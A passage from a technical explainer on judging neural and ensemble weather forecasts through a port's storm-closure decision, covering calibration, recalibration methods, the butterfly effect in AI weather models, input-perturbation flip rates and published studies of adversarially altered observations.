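where *y* is the observed speed and the bracketed term is the 1 or 0. This amounts to a Brier score summed over every possible wind threshold. Suppose a three-member ensemble forecasts 20, 30 and 40 knots, and the wind turns out to be 30. The probability is wrong by a third at every speed between 20 and 40 knots, so the CRPS is 20 × 1/9, or 2.2 knots. For a single forecast, the CRPS is just the absolute error. The port cares mainly about whether the wind reaches gale force, at 34 knots, and the CRPS gives this speed no special weight.

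### What average calibration hides

A model can be calibrated on average but wrong at the probabilities that determine whether the port closes. Suppose a model forecasts 4% half the time and 9% the other half, while storms follow 6% of the 4% forecasts and 7% of the 9% forecasts. The average forecast and the overall storm frequency are both 6.5%. The expected calibration error (ECE), a popular summary of calibration, sorts forecasts into groups and averages the gaps between each group's average forecast and its storm frequency. If each group is ten points wide, forecasts of 4% and 9% fall into the same group and the ECE is zero, even though the port loses an average of 0.4 million when it stays open on a forecast of 4%.

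Errors can also cancel out between subgroups that receive the same forecast. Suppose the model gives 4% for both winter gales and tropical storms, equally often, and the true chances are 1% and 7%. Its 4% forecasts are calibrated, but the port should close for the tropical storms and loses 0.8 million each time it stays open. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the variation in true probability among cases with the same forecast "grouping loss". Adjusting the forecasts or the threshold cannot remove it, because any rule that uses only the forecast treats all the 4% cases alike. One remedy is multicalibration, which calibrates the model within many subgroups. In Perez-Lebel and colleagues' experiments on language-processing tasks, it was a promising alternative to further training that needs less computation. Van Calster and colleagues suggest a separate calibration plot for each important subgroup,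 but consider it practically impossible to get the probability right for every combination of inputs.

Extreme events need a check of their own. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, define tail calibration by two conditions, which must hold ever more closely as one looks at higher and higher values:

- *Occurrence:* the event exceeds the high value as often as the forecasts imply.
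- *Severity:* when the event does exceed it, the size of the excess follows the distribution that was forecast. For example, half of the excesses should be larger than the forecast median excess.

*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) applies similar conditions at a single fixed value, which suits a port whose cranes fail at a known wind speed. A forecaster can meet one condition without meeting the other. For example, a forecaster who doubles the probability of every wind above 64 knots gets the severity right but the occurrence wrong. Another might predict the right number of such winds over the years without knowing which days will be the worst, and so underestimate the severity on those days.

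Allen and colleagues show that a forecast can be calibrated by ordinary measures without being calibrated in the tail, where the extreme events lie. They also cite a proof that no proper score can distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail. A good continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is therefore poor evidence that a model's probabilities for hurricane-force winds are reliable, particularly if it is a neural model trained on few examples of them.

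### How many forecasts a check needs

Checking calibration near a threshold takes a lot of data. If the event occurs after a fraction *q* of *n* independent forecasts, the 95% confidence interval for its true frequency is approximately *q* ± 1.96√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*). For a frequency of 5% and 200 forecasts, the interval is ±3 percentage points. Narrowing it to ±1 point takes about 1,800 forecasts.

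Even 200 past forecasts may not be enough to show whether a port should close. Suppose the port needs to close if the chance of a storm is above 5%, and storms followed 16 (8%) of 200 past forecasts of 4%. The 95% confidence interval for the true chance runs from 4.2% to 11.8%, so the port can be fairly sure that the forecasts are too low, but not that the true chance is above 5%.

These numbers count only forecasts close to the threshold. If one forecast in ten is near 5%, the port needs 2,000 forecasts to get 200 relevant ones. Forecasts issued every six hours for the same storm are not independent, so they provide less information than the same number of independent forecasts. A small check that detects no miscalibration is weak evidence that a model is calibrated, and Van Calster and colleagues warn that people wrongly use such results to claim good calibration. In a very large sample,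 a statistical test can detect miscalibration too small to matter. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a calibration plot with confidence intervals, which shows how large the error is and at which predicted probabilities it occurs.

### Correcting the probabilities

Recalibration replaces each forecast with an estimate of how often the event happened after similar forecasts in the past. An analyst fits a curve that maps forecasts to observed frequencies, using cases the model did not train on, then applies it to new forecasts without changing the model.

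**Platt scaling** assumes that the curve has a simple shape. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, describe a version that works with log odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*):

corrected log odds = *α* × original log odds + *β*.

The fitting procedure chooses the *α* and *β* that minimise log loss on the past cases. Log loss is a proper score that penalises confident mistakes heavily. The parameter *β* moves all the probabilities up or down, while *α* spreads them out or draws them together. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.74, the odds roughly double, so a forecast of 4% becomes 8% and the port closes. A forecast of 2.5% becomes about 5%, so the port could instead leave the forecasts alone and lower its closing threshold from 5% to 2.5%. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that the two approaches lead to the same decisions, provided the storm frequency never falls as the forecast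 rises. Moving the threshold saves no effort because it requires the same calibration data.

Platt scaling has only two parameters, so it can work with fairly few cases, but it fails if the real curve has a shape they can't produce. For example, a model's forecasts might be too low near 5% but about right at 2% and 20%, and no choice of *α* and *β* would correct that. Temperature scaling, a common method for neural networks, sets *β* to zero and adjusts only *α*. A forecast of 50% therefore stays at 50%, and the method can't correct a model whose forecasts are too low throughout.

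**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher forecast never means a lower chance of the event. It sorts past cases by forecast and merges neighbouring groups where the event became less frequent as the forecast rose. Suppose storms followed 3% of the 2% forecasts, 8% of the 4% forecasts and 6% of the 6% forecasts, with the same number of cases in each group. The frequency drops from 8% to 6% between the last two groups, so the method merges them and assigns 7% to both.

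This method can fit a curve of any rising shape, but with little data it also fits chance variation. Merging forecasts into groups removes distinctions that the original model made. If no storm followed any of the lowest forecasts, the method sets the probability of a storm for those forecasts to exactly zero, which would be dangerous for a port that faces a loss of 40 million. A variant that connects the groups with sloping lines instead of flat steps did better in tests by Berta and colleagues.

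**Statistical post-processing** corrects a whole ensemble. A typical method assumes the wind follows a distribution of known shape, such as a normal distribution. It predicts the distribution's mean from the ensemble's mean, and the distribution's variance from the ensemble's variance, using coefficients that minimise the CRPS on past forecasts for that location. Suppose an ensemble has a mean of 26 knots and a standard deviation of 4, giving a 2% chance of a gale. If past winds averaged 2 knots above the forecasts and varied one and a half times as much as the ensemble, the corrected mean is 28 and the corrected standard deviation is 6. The chance of a gale is then 16%, and the port should close.

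This correction assumes that past errors will continue. An upgrade to the weather model can immediately make the coefficients obsolete, and a distribution that fits ordinary winds may give the wrong probabilities for extreme ones. Correcting each location separately can also lose the correlation between locations, which matters to a shipping company deciding about several ports at once.

None of these corrections gives a model new information, and a correction can improve calibration while destroying discrimination. Berta and colleagues therefore judge a method by whether it improves a proper score on new cases, since the score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

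### How well calibrated current networks are

Earlier studies found that neural networks were usually overconfident, but some newer ones are underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six image networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. ConvNeXt, a newer network, chose the right category 86.2% of the time but was underconfident. Its ECE was 0.094, meaning that its confidence differed from its accuracy by about nine points on average. The Vision Transformer, an older network, was right less often (81.8%) but had a lower ECE of 0.038. Recalibration by temperature scaling, using 10% of the test images set aside for this purpose, reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer.

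The corrections did not always work as well on other images. On the most heavily corrupted photographs, temperature scaling raised the ECE of a network called EVA by 0.034. Recalibration helped as much on images of skin lesions as on photographs, but less on breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. These figures also cover only how closely a network's confidence in its first choice matches how often that choice is right, so a port could not rely on them to tell whether a 5% chance is really 5%.

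Other current networks are also overconfident. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) covers seven networks that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from images, tested on 13 datasets. All seven were overconfident wherever the data allowed a comparison, and most overconfident where their confidence was highest. The researchers also trained the part of a network that produces confidence values as far as its training objective allowed. It was then calibrated on the training images but overconfident on new ones. A correction with two constants removed most of the error for a dataset as a whole, but not for individual scenes.

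Risk scores are usually computed from tables of records, and their quality depends heavily on the model used. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (Manokhin, 2026) ranked 21 models on 30 yes-or-no prediction tasks, with five test sets per task. Relative to the other models, neural networks showed every combination of good and bad calibration and discrimination. TabPFN and TabICL did well on both, TabM discriminated well but was poorly calibrated, TabTransformer was well calibrated but discriminated poorly, and a basic multilayer network did poorly on both. Widely used decision-tree models varied just as much, with a statistical test finding significant miscalibration in 40% of the test sets for CatBoost and 97% for XGBoost. Manokhin notes that this test mainly compares the average forecast with the base rate, so it can miss the kind of error that would mislead the port.

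Routinely recalibrating every model can do harm. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) applied five recalibration methods to the same 21 models. Platt scaling reduced log loss by almost 10% on average but improved only 49.8% of cases, so large gains in some cases outweighed losses in others. Isotonic regression made log loss slightly worse on average. Beta calibration and Venn-Abers prediction performed best. Beta calibration, a more flexible relative of Platt scaling, improved 67.1% of cases. Venn-Abers prediction fits isotonic regression twice, once with the new example labelled as having the event and once with it labelled as not having it. Strong models such as CatBoost and TabICL seldom benefited from any method. Part of the harm may have come from holding back data for recalibration, which left less for training.

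Berta and colleagues found a similar pattern in nearly 2,000 experiments, none of which included language models. They ranked the correction methods and the uncorrected model together by Brier score. In 832 experiments with established models on tables of records, the uncorrected model beat about half of the correction methods, and even the best method beat only about 60% of its competitors. In 13 experiments with image networks, Platt scaling on log odds beat more than 80% of its competitors, while the uncorrected network beat fewer than 20%.

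## What small differences in the input do to the prediction

Weather measurements are always slightly wrong, so a port needs to know how much its storm probability would change if the measurements were slightly different. A good predictor is as sensitive to its input as the actual outcome is, so a predictor can fail by changing its prediction too little or too much. If a 50 km shift in a storm's position today would send it to a different country next week, the same shift in its measured position should change the forecast. Saving a scan in another file format doesn't change the tumour it shows, so it shouldn't change the prediction.

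Either fault can lead the port to the wrong decision. Suppose a storm hits the port if it passes within 50 km. The most likely track passes 150 km away, but because of errors in today's measurements, the actual track will differ from it by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 100 km. The chance of a hit is then about 14%, and the port should close. A model half as sensitive as the atmosphere would give a standard deviation of 50 km and a 2% chance of a hit, so the port would stay open. Now suppose the most likely track passes 300 km away. The chance of a hit is 0.6%, but a model twice as sensitive as the atmosphere would give 7%, and the port would close unnecessarily.

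### Error growth and the two-week limit

The atmosphere is chaotic, meaning that small differences in its state grow into large ones. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) reports that the uncertainty in current forecasts doubles in about a day. The paper measures uncertainty as a variance, so the typical error in the wind doubles about every two days.

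With steady doubling, an error of size *e* grows to *e* × 2^(*t*/2) after *t* days. If a forecast becomes useless when its error reaches *E*, it is useful for

2 × log₂(*E*/*e*) days.

Halving the initial error therefore extends the forecast by two days, and making it a thousand times smaller extends it by about 20. If errors always grew this way, forecasters could predict as far ahead as they liked by measuring the atmosphere precisely enough.

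In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the weather can be predicted only a limited time ahead, because errors in its small features grow faster than errors in its large ones. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* summarises his claim that the range of predictability is finite if small-scale errors spread to larger scales and errors double faster at smaller scales. Lorenz's better-known 1963 model of chaos can't show this because, as Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* explains, its equations do not describe how flows of different sizes interact.

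A sum shows why the range is finite. Suppose an error takes 5 days to spread from the second-largest weather systems to the largest, which are twice the size. Suppose each earlier doubling in size takes 60% as long as the one after it. However small the feature in which the error starts, it reaches the largest systems within

5 + 3 + 1.8 + 1.08 + … = 5/(1 − 0.6) = 12.5 days.

In an example with invented figures, where each step down halves the size of the weather features, an error that starts four steps below the largest features takes 10.9 days to reach them. If forecasters measured features a thousand times smaller, the error would start ten steps further down, but this would extend the forecast by only 1.6 days, to 12.5. Lorenz's estimate of the limit for the real atmosphere was similar, at about two weeks.

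According to the same paper, the main objection to Lorenz's model is that it uses an equation for two-dimensional flow while emphasising results for turbulence with a "5/3" energy spectrum. The spectrum describes how the wind's energy is divided among eddies of different sizes, and it determines whether small eddies evolve faster than large ones. If they did not, the steps in the sum would not get shorter and there would be no limit. However, later simulations with full weather models have supported a limit. Selz and Craig describe three stages in these simulations. Tiny errors first grow in storm clouds and change the whole cloud pattern within 6 to 12 hours. Waves and outflowing air then carry the errors away from the clouds. Finally, the errors grow with the large weather systems until nothing is predictable.

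Current forecasts start with errors large enough to go straight to the third stage. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that initial errors are ten times the size at which growth from small scales would become the main problem. Durran and Gingrich (2014) also suggest that large-scale errors may often be what limits regional forecasts. Forecasters can therefore still extend forecasts by several days by measuring the atmosphere better, but each further improvement will eventually add less.

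### How an ensemble turns sensitivity into a probability

Forecasters use ensembles to find out how much unavoidable measurement errors might change a forecast. They alter the estimated state of the atmosphere by amounts typical of its error, run a forecast from each altered state and count how many of the predicted storms hit the port. Physics-based ensembles usually also vary how the model treats processes too small for its grid. Some neural ensembles instead start every forecast from the same state and draw random numbers as it runs.

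The count is a good probability only if the tracks spread apart as much as real storms would from the same range of starting states. For Typhoon Khanun in 2023, the early tracks spread too little. *Solving the puzzle of tropical cyclone track bifurcation* (2026) reports that up to 29 July every member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble predicted a similar track towards China. China prepared for landfall, but mainland Japan did not. On 30 July a second group of tracks appeared, heading towards Japan, and Khanun followed that route.

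The study then looked in ECMWF's single deterministic forecasts for a "fate boundary", a line separating positions from which a storm would continue straight from those from which it would curve away. Khanun was on the China side but close to the line, so a small error in its position could change which country it was predicted to approach. The curving path was already present in the forecast of 27 July, three days before any ensemble member took it. Khanun alone can't show how often such a boundary would raise a false alarm, but it does show that a storm can be hard to predict even when ensemble members agree closely.

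Ensemble members can also agree in this way by chance. If each of 50 members independently has a 5% chance of hitting the port, there is an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) that none will. A port with a 5% threshold should not treat zero hits out of 50 as proof that its risk is zero.

### The butterfly effect in neural weather models

The butterfly effect, in the sense Selz and Craig use, is the rapid growth of tiny errors from small scales to the whole atmosphere, which sets a limit on prediction. In a pilot study in 2023 they had found no sign of it in a neural model called Pangu-Weather. They then tested six models with different designs:

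- **Pangu-Weather and Aurora** are transformers, and Aurora is much larger and learned from more varied data.
- **FourCastNet** works on the wave patterns that make up a weather map.
- **GraphCast** passes information between points on a network covering the globe.
- **NeuralGCM** computes large-scale air flow from physical equations and uses a neural network for the rest.
- **GenCast** produces forecasts by gradually removing random noise.

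For comparison, Selz and Craig ran ICON, a German physics-based model, at four grid spacings from 2.5 to 80 km. The finest version simulates storm clouds directly. The coarsest is about as smooth as most of the neural models, so smoothness alone could not explain a difference between them and ICON.

Each model made five forecasts from slightly different starting states. Selz and Craig took the differences from ECMWF's own estimates of its measurement uncertainty and cut them to 0.1% of their normal size. They also gave GenCast the same random numbers in all five runs, so that only the starting states differed. All the runs began on 26 June 2021, when there were strong storms over North America, and lasted three days. The researchers then looked for six characteristics of the butterfly effect. The models fell into two groups:

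| Characteristic | ICON | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast growth in the first 12 hours | Yes | No | Some, by widely varying amounts |
| Growth where rain is falling | Yes | No | No |
| Pattern unlike that of an ordinary ensemble | Yes (correlation about 0.2) | No (above 0.5) | Varies |
| Growth starting at the smallest scales | Yes | No | Partly |
| Growth mainly through air spreading out or converging | Yes (over 50%) | No (30–40%) | No |
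| A limit to prediction | 12–13 days | None | 15–17 days in the clearest cases |

The first group contained Pangu-Weather and Aurora, and the second contained GraphCast and GenCast. FourCastNet and NeuralGCM fell in different groups depending on the hardware. On a graphics processor (GPU), which people normally use for these models, both showed faster early growth and fell in the second group. On an ordinary processor (CPU), neither did, so both fell in the first group. GraphCast stayed in the second group on a CPU, but its spread was about a fifth as large as on a GPU.

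Rounding errors probably caused the early spread in the second group. Neural models often use fewer digits on a GPU, and the resulting rounding errors can be larger than the tiny differences Selz and Craig had introduced. GPUs can also give slightly different results each time they run the same calculation. The spread looked like noise scattered evenly over the map, so these models' sensitivity did not come from the storms where real errors grow.

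In ICON at its finest grid spacing, the variance between the forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, so wind differences grew about 300-fold. To find each model's limit, Selz and Craig ran 45-day forecasts from ten sizes of initial error, from 100% down to 0.1%, and measured how long the spread took to reach a quarter of its maximum. They left out ICON's 2.5 km version because it needed too much computation. At ICON's coarser spacings, reducing the errors below about 10% extended this time less and less. In the first group of neural models, reducing them kept extending it at the same rate, as if perfect measurements would allow forecasts of any length. The exact limits depend on the chosen level of spread, and the experiments used one starting date, but the contrast between ICON and the first group is too large for either choice to explain.

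### Why the forecasts are still good

The missing butterfly effect makes little difference to today's forecasts because their initial errors are a thousand times larger than those in the test. Errors of this size grow mainly with large weather systems, and the neural models reproduce that growth. After about two days, the spread grew at a similar rate in all of Selz and Craig's experiments, including those with ICON. They found no indication that the missing effect currently harms forecasts, but they name two possible exceptions: heavy storms over continents and tropical cyclones that turn into mid-latitude storms. The second might well matter for a port on the US east coast.

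Models trained to produce ensembles seem to spread realistically at the scales that matter most for storm tracks. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared 50-member ensembles from AIFS-ENS, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and a version of NeuralGCM with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For features thousands of kilometres across, the spread of all four matched the growth of ECMWF's after about 12 hours. At about 400 km, three began with about the right variance, but the NeuralGCM ensemble began with less than a tenth of the expected variance and did not catch up. The experiment used the same starting date as Selz and Craig's, so it is not independent evidence about other weather.

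Researchers disagree about why the effect is missing. Selz and Craig point to the training data. Neural models learn from past weather maps that contain ordinary measurement errors, so the maps don't show what a difference a thousand times smaller would do. Most models also learn by minimising their average error, which rewards giving nearly the same forecast for nearly the same map.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, also blame the training data, but for leaving out small and fast features. They tested this on a simple mathematical system in which slow variables interact with fast ones. Networks that learned only from widely spaced values of the slow variables made good forecasts but showed no butterfly effect. Networks that saw every variable at every time step showed something like the effect, but their forecasts were about seven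 times worse. All the networks were trained to minimise average error, so that is probably not the main reason the butterfly effect was missing.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, whose versions step forward 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours at a time. With 24-hour steps, forecasts were skilful for 9.3 days and small errors grew slowly. With 1-hour steps, small errors grew quickly, much as in ICON, but forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days. Part of the fast growth may be an artefact, because the 1-hour version produced more variation at the smallest scales than real weather maps contain. Hassanzadeh and colleagues stress that the steadier models are still chaotic, because small errors grow in them, but tiny errors grow no faster than larger ones.

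If this explanation is right, neural models forecast well partly because they learn how small features usually affect large ones without also simulating the errors in the small ones. A steadier model can then give a better single forecast. But the port also needs a probability, which requires the spread of forecasts to be right.

### Ensembles made by perturbing the input

Running a deterministic neural model many times from altered starting states is a way to get probabilities that takes little compute. If the model responds too little to the alterations, the predicted tracks will stay too close together and the probabilities will be too extreme. Chen and colleagues cite a study that tried three kinds of perturbation on Pangu-Weather and found that all three underestimated the uncertainty.

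*On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues, 2026) tests 50-member ensembles made from three deterministic models, FuXi, GraphCast and SFNO, on the floods in Pakistan and the heatwave in China in August 2022, and on extremes around the world. The researchers perturbed the input in four ways. Two added smooth random patterns to the weather map. The other two used bred vectors, which are made by running a model from two slightly different states, scaling down the difference between the forecasts, and repeating. This picks out the errors that the model amplifies most.

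The choice of model mattered more than the choice of perturbation, and random perturbations did about as well as bred vectors. Perturbing the inputs narrowed the gap with AIFS-ENS and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, but all the perturbed ensembles had less probabilistic skill than those two. The perturbed ensembles predicted extreme temperatures better than extreme rain.

Almeida and colleagues had to tune the size of the perturbations. For one of the random methods, they chose 35% of each variable's normal variation. If a model's predictions vary too little, a developer can therefore widen their spread by using larger perturbations. But a size that is right on average can be too small for a storm near a fate boundary and too large for one on a predictable course. Before using such an ensemble, the port should check its calibration separately for storms whose tracks were hard to predict.

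Typhoon Khanun's sharp turns made it a popular test of whether neural models' predictions change too little when the input changes. Leung (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, reports that under certain conditions Pangu-Weather's track for the storm can be sensitive to small changes in its starting data. *Kunyu* (2023), by the developers of a competing model, compared forecasts from four starting times, 12 hours apart. Other neural models that minimise average error predicted the turn one or two forecasts later than Kunyu and ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. A delay of 12 to 24 hours would use up all the time a port needs to clear its berths. The comparison covers a single storm, and Kunyu's developers have an interest in the result. Leung's finding is compatible with it, because a model can respond to some changes in its input and still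 respond too late to the ones that matter.

The effect also depends heavily on which part of the input changes. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) searched for the initial perturbation that would grow most in FuXi's forecast of Typhoon Chanthu. This perturbation moved the forecast track markedly westward, towards the South China Sea. Some of the important changes were about 600 km from the storm's centre, and others were over western China. Random perturbations may miss such combinations, so an ensemble can have a small spread even when a plausible measurement error would shift the forecast track.

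### When a harmless change flips the decision

Some changes to an input have no effect on the event being predicted, such as saving a patient's scan in another format or rewording a question about an election. Rewording the question can still change a language model's answer. The flip rate is the share of cases in which an irrelevant change to the input changes the decision.

A decision flips only if the probability crosses the threshold *t*, so a forecast of *p* has to move by at least |*p* − *t*|. At the port, where the threshold is 5%, a forecast of 4% has to rise by just over one percentage point to flip the decision, but a forecast of 40% has to fall by 35 points.

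The flip rate therefore depends on how far forecasts move and how many of them are near the threshold. An upward shift of *s* points flips the forecasts that were less than *s* points below the threshold, and a downward shift flips those just above it. If each percentage point near the threshold contains a share *d* of all forecasts, and the average shift in either direction is *m* points, then

flip rate ≈ *d* × *m*,

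provided that the shifts are small and similar for all forecasts near the threshold. If 4% of the port's forecasts are in each percentage point around 5%, and a harmless change moves them by half a point on average, about 2% of its decisions will flip. The same model would have a much lower flip rate at a port with a threshold of 50%, if few forecasts were near 50%.

As with miscalibration, a flip costs more the further the true chance is from the threshold. Wrongly staying open costs the port an average of 0.4 million if the true chance is 6% and 10 million if it is 30%. A correct forecast has to fall much further to cause the larger loss, so a tester should report the size of the shifts as well as the flip rate.

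### Rounding, re-encoding, missing values and retraining

Rounding is the easiest change to analyse because its size is limited. If software rounds the port's probabilities to the nearest whole percent, no forecast moves by more than half a percentage point, so the decision can flip only for forecasts between 4.5% and 5.5%. Rounding inside a model is harder to bound because later calculations can amplify it. For this reason, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM gave different results on a CPU and a GPU. Selz and Craig consider this noise irrelevant for ordinary forecasts, whose initial errors are much larger. It could still matter to a port that compares two runs whose probabilities are on either side of 5%.

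**Re-encoding** can have much larger effects. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) measured how often six mild changes to an image altered the label a network chose. They used four networks that had learned general features from ImageNet photographs, and trained only the last layer for each new task. The table gives the average percentage of labels that flipped.

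| Change to the image | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Larger photographs (STL-10) | Landscapes (Intel-Scene) | Retinal scans (OCTMNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 21.7 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Slight noise | 6.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 21.9 |
| Slight blur | 9.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 14.9 |
| Rotation by 2° | 9.8 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| 10% brighter | 2.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| 10% more contrast | 2.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 3.6 |

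The changes hardly affected what the pictures showed. A separate vision-language model gave the original label to all 360 altered photographs it checked, but it did not check any retinal scans. The size of a change was a poor guide to its effect. On the small photographs, extra brightness changed the pixels about twice as much as JPEG compression did but flipped far fewer labels. The retinal scans were only 28 pixels wide, so small that the rotation left them unchanged, and the networks labelled fewer than two-thirds of them correctly. These flip rates are therefore weak evidence about a clinical system working on full-size scans, but they show that a flip rate measured on one kind of image may not apply to another.

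**Missing values** can cause flips that all go in the same direction. Suppose doctors treat patients whose predicted risk of sepsis is at least 10%, and one patient's is 12%, partly because of a high blood lactate of 4. If the lab result is late, the software might fill in a typical value of 1.5. If each unit of lactate adds 0.3 to the log odds, the predicted risk falls to 6% and the patient goes untreated. Typical values come mostly from patients without sepsis, so filling them in tends to lower the predicted risk for the sickest patients and cause missed cases. But if a doctor skipped the test because the patient looked well, the lower prediction may be correct. A tester can measure the flip rate by deleting results that exist and comparing the predictions with and without them, which keeps the patient's condition the same.

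Retraining a model on the same data can also change individual predictions. Training usually starts with random weights and presents the examples in a random order, both of which depend on a number called the seed. Two seeds can produce models that are equally accurate but make different mistakes. If each model is wrong in 10% of yes-or-no cases, they could disagree in anywhere from 0% of cases, when they make the same mistakes, to 20%, when their mistakes never overlap. A patient could therefore get different decisions from two equally accurate models.

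Averages can hide this disagreement. Kalita and Singh repeated every experiment with three seeds, and the networks' average consistency under the six changes varied little (standard deviation at most 0.005). But two networks can have the same average even if they are unstable on different images. To detect disagreement, developers have to compare the retrained models' decisions case by case.

Averaging the probabilities of several retrained models reduces the problem. If the seed moves each forecast independently with a standard deviation of one percentage point, averaging four models cuts this to half a point and, by the formula above, roughly halves the flip rate. Averaging does not correct errors that all the models share, such as giving too little weight to a rare kind of storm.

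### What consistency adds to plain confidence

A prediction that flips after a harmless change to the input looks fragile, so it seems reasonable to try a few such changes and trust the prediction only if it stays the same. Kalita and Singh asked whether this test adds any information beyond the model's confidence, which is the probability the model gives to its chosen label. Their consistency score combined the share of altered copies that kept the original label with the change in confidence.

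On ordinary images, plain confidence separated right from wrong predictions better than the consistency score did, with an AUC of 0.876 compared with 0.819. Confidence also did better on average in every family of models tested. Computing the consistency score required running the network seven times per image, which took 8 to 15 times as long.

The reason is similar to the port's rule for flips. An image network gives each label a raw score and chooses the label with the highest. The margin is the gap between the top two scores. If a change moves the whole set of scores by a distance *D*, the label can flip only if the margin is at most √2 × *D*. The margin shrinks by this maximum when the top score falls by *D*/√2 and the runner-up rises by the same amount. The original output already contains the margin, so consistency can add information only if wrong predictions move further than right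 ones with the same margin. In the experiments, the distance moved barely separated wrong predictions from right ones among images with similar margins, with an AUC of 0.515, where chance is 0.5.

Consistency did help when something had distorted the network's confidence. In very noisy photographs, networks often made wrong predictions with high confidence, and the consistency score's AUC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. Blurring was the most useful check because it removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on that noise. But when Kalita and Singh trained a detector to combine consistency with confidence, it gained almost nothing on noisy images unless its training had included other kinds of noise.

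The consistency score also detected images deliberately altered to fool a network, with an AUC of 0.83 for the smallest alterations, compared with 0.37 for confidence. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it, but doing so made the attack less likely to change the network's prediction. In one test, the AUC fell to 0.09, but the share of attacks that changed the prediction also fell, from 98% to 6%.

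A prediction can also be stable and wrong. One network recognised only 12% of the retinal scans that showed drusen (deposits under the retina). Such scans had been rare in its training data. Its wrong labels for the drusen scans were as stable as its other labels, so a hospital that treated stability as evidence that a label was correct would have trusted these mistakes.

Kalita and Singh also derive a way to use harmless changes that takes less computation. A tester applies the changes to a set of past cases and records the largest shift in each prediction. A new prediction counts as stable only if its distance from the threshold is greater than, say, 95% of those shifts. If 95% of the port's past forecasts moved by less than 1.5 points, the port would treat forecasts below 3.5% or above 6.5% as stable. If the new cases resemble the past ones, at most 5% of all forecasts will both pass this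 test and flip under a harmless change. The tester does not need to know whether storms followed, which helps when storms are rare.

In 84 runs at this 5% level, the image networks' actual rate of stable-looking predictions that flipped was only 0.02%. But the test was very strict and passed just 23% of images. It passed only 1.2% of the small photographs for the four networks in the table, so most predictions would still have needed another check.

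### Deliberately altered observations

People may also change the input on purpose. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, Santos and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2014 intrusion into the systems of NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, that disrupted satellite data. It also mentions a French investigation into suspected tampering with temperature sensors at a Paris airport, after unusual readings coincided with profitable bets on the weather.

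Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, found that altering less than 0.1% of the measurements could make GenCast forecast hurricanes, heatwaves, heavy rain and other extreme events that did not happen. A single polar-orbiting satellite supplies a larger share of the measurements than that, and nearly a hundred such satellites are in use. The alterations could also hide real events, and in one example the forecast showed Hurricane Katrina missing New Orleans. Each alteration was within the normal error of the measurements, and even under ideal conditions, attempts to detect the tampering succeeded less than 3.1% of the time.

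Deng and colleagues diverted GraphCast's forecast track of Hurricane Maria, mainly by altering the forecast before it reached the software that locates storms. They also used the altered forecasts to work out how to alter the original observations. A port therefore has to protect the data passing between programs as well as the measurements.

These results are compatible with the finding that neural models are too steady, because a model can be insensitive to almost all small changes in the input and still respond strongly to a few. The two kinds of study also changed the input in different ways. Selz and Craig used differences a thousand times smaller than normal measurement error and did not choose them to move a particular storm. Imgrund and colleagues allowed changes close to the size of ordinary errors and chose them for their effect.

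A model may correctly change its forecast when an observation is altered. If Katrina would have taken a different track had the atmosphere really been in the altered state, the model's response is correct, and ordinary measurement error alone was enough to make New Orleans's risk uncertain. If the real storm would not have responded, the model is too sensitive. Either way, a forecast based on the altered observation misleads the port, because the storm follows the actual atmosphere.

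An ensemble may not reveal such tampering, because members that all start from the same altered state can agree closely on the wrong track. Comparing the forecast with another centre's helps only if that centre did not use the same altered measurements. Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying large-scale use of AI weather models unless users can fully trust the data sources. This recommendation assumes an attacker who knows the model in full and can alter its input data. Leading models are often public, so altering the data is probably the harder of the two.

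## Conditions unlike the training data

Even accurate observations can lead to a bad forecast if they describe conditions that were rare or absent in the model's training data. A port that relies on a model trained on forty years of weather assumes that the next storm will resemble some of the storms in those years. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the cases in which people use the model, and the remedy depends on what has changed.

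### What can change

**Input shift**, or covariate shift, is a change in how often different inputs occur, while the chance of the event for each input stays the same. Suppose 95% of the storms in a model's training data were winter gales and 5% were tropical storms. When the model gives a 4% chance that a storm will reach the port, the true chance is 4% for a gale but 8% for a tropical storm. In the training data, 4.2% of the storms with that forecast reached the port, so the error hardly mattered. If tropical storms come to make up half of all cases, 6% will reach the port, and the port will stay open when it should close.

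A developer can correct for the new mix by giving each tropical storm ten times its old weight in training and each gale about half. But this works only if the training data contain some tropical storms. Otherwise, the model has to extrapolate from gales.

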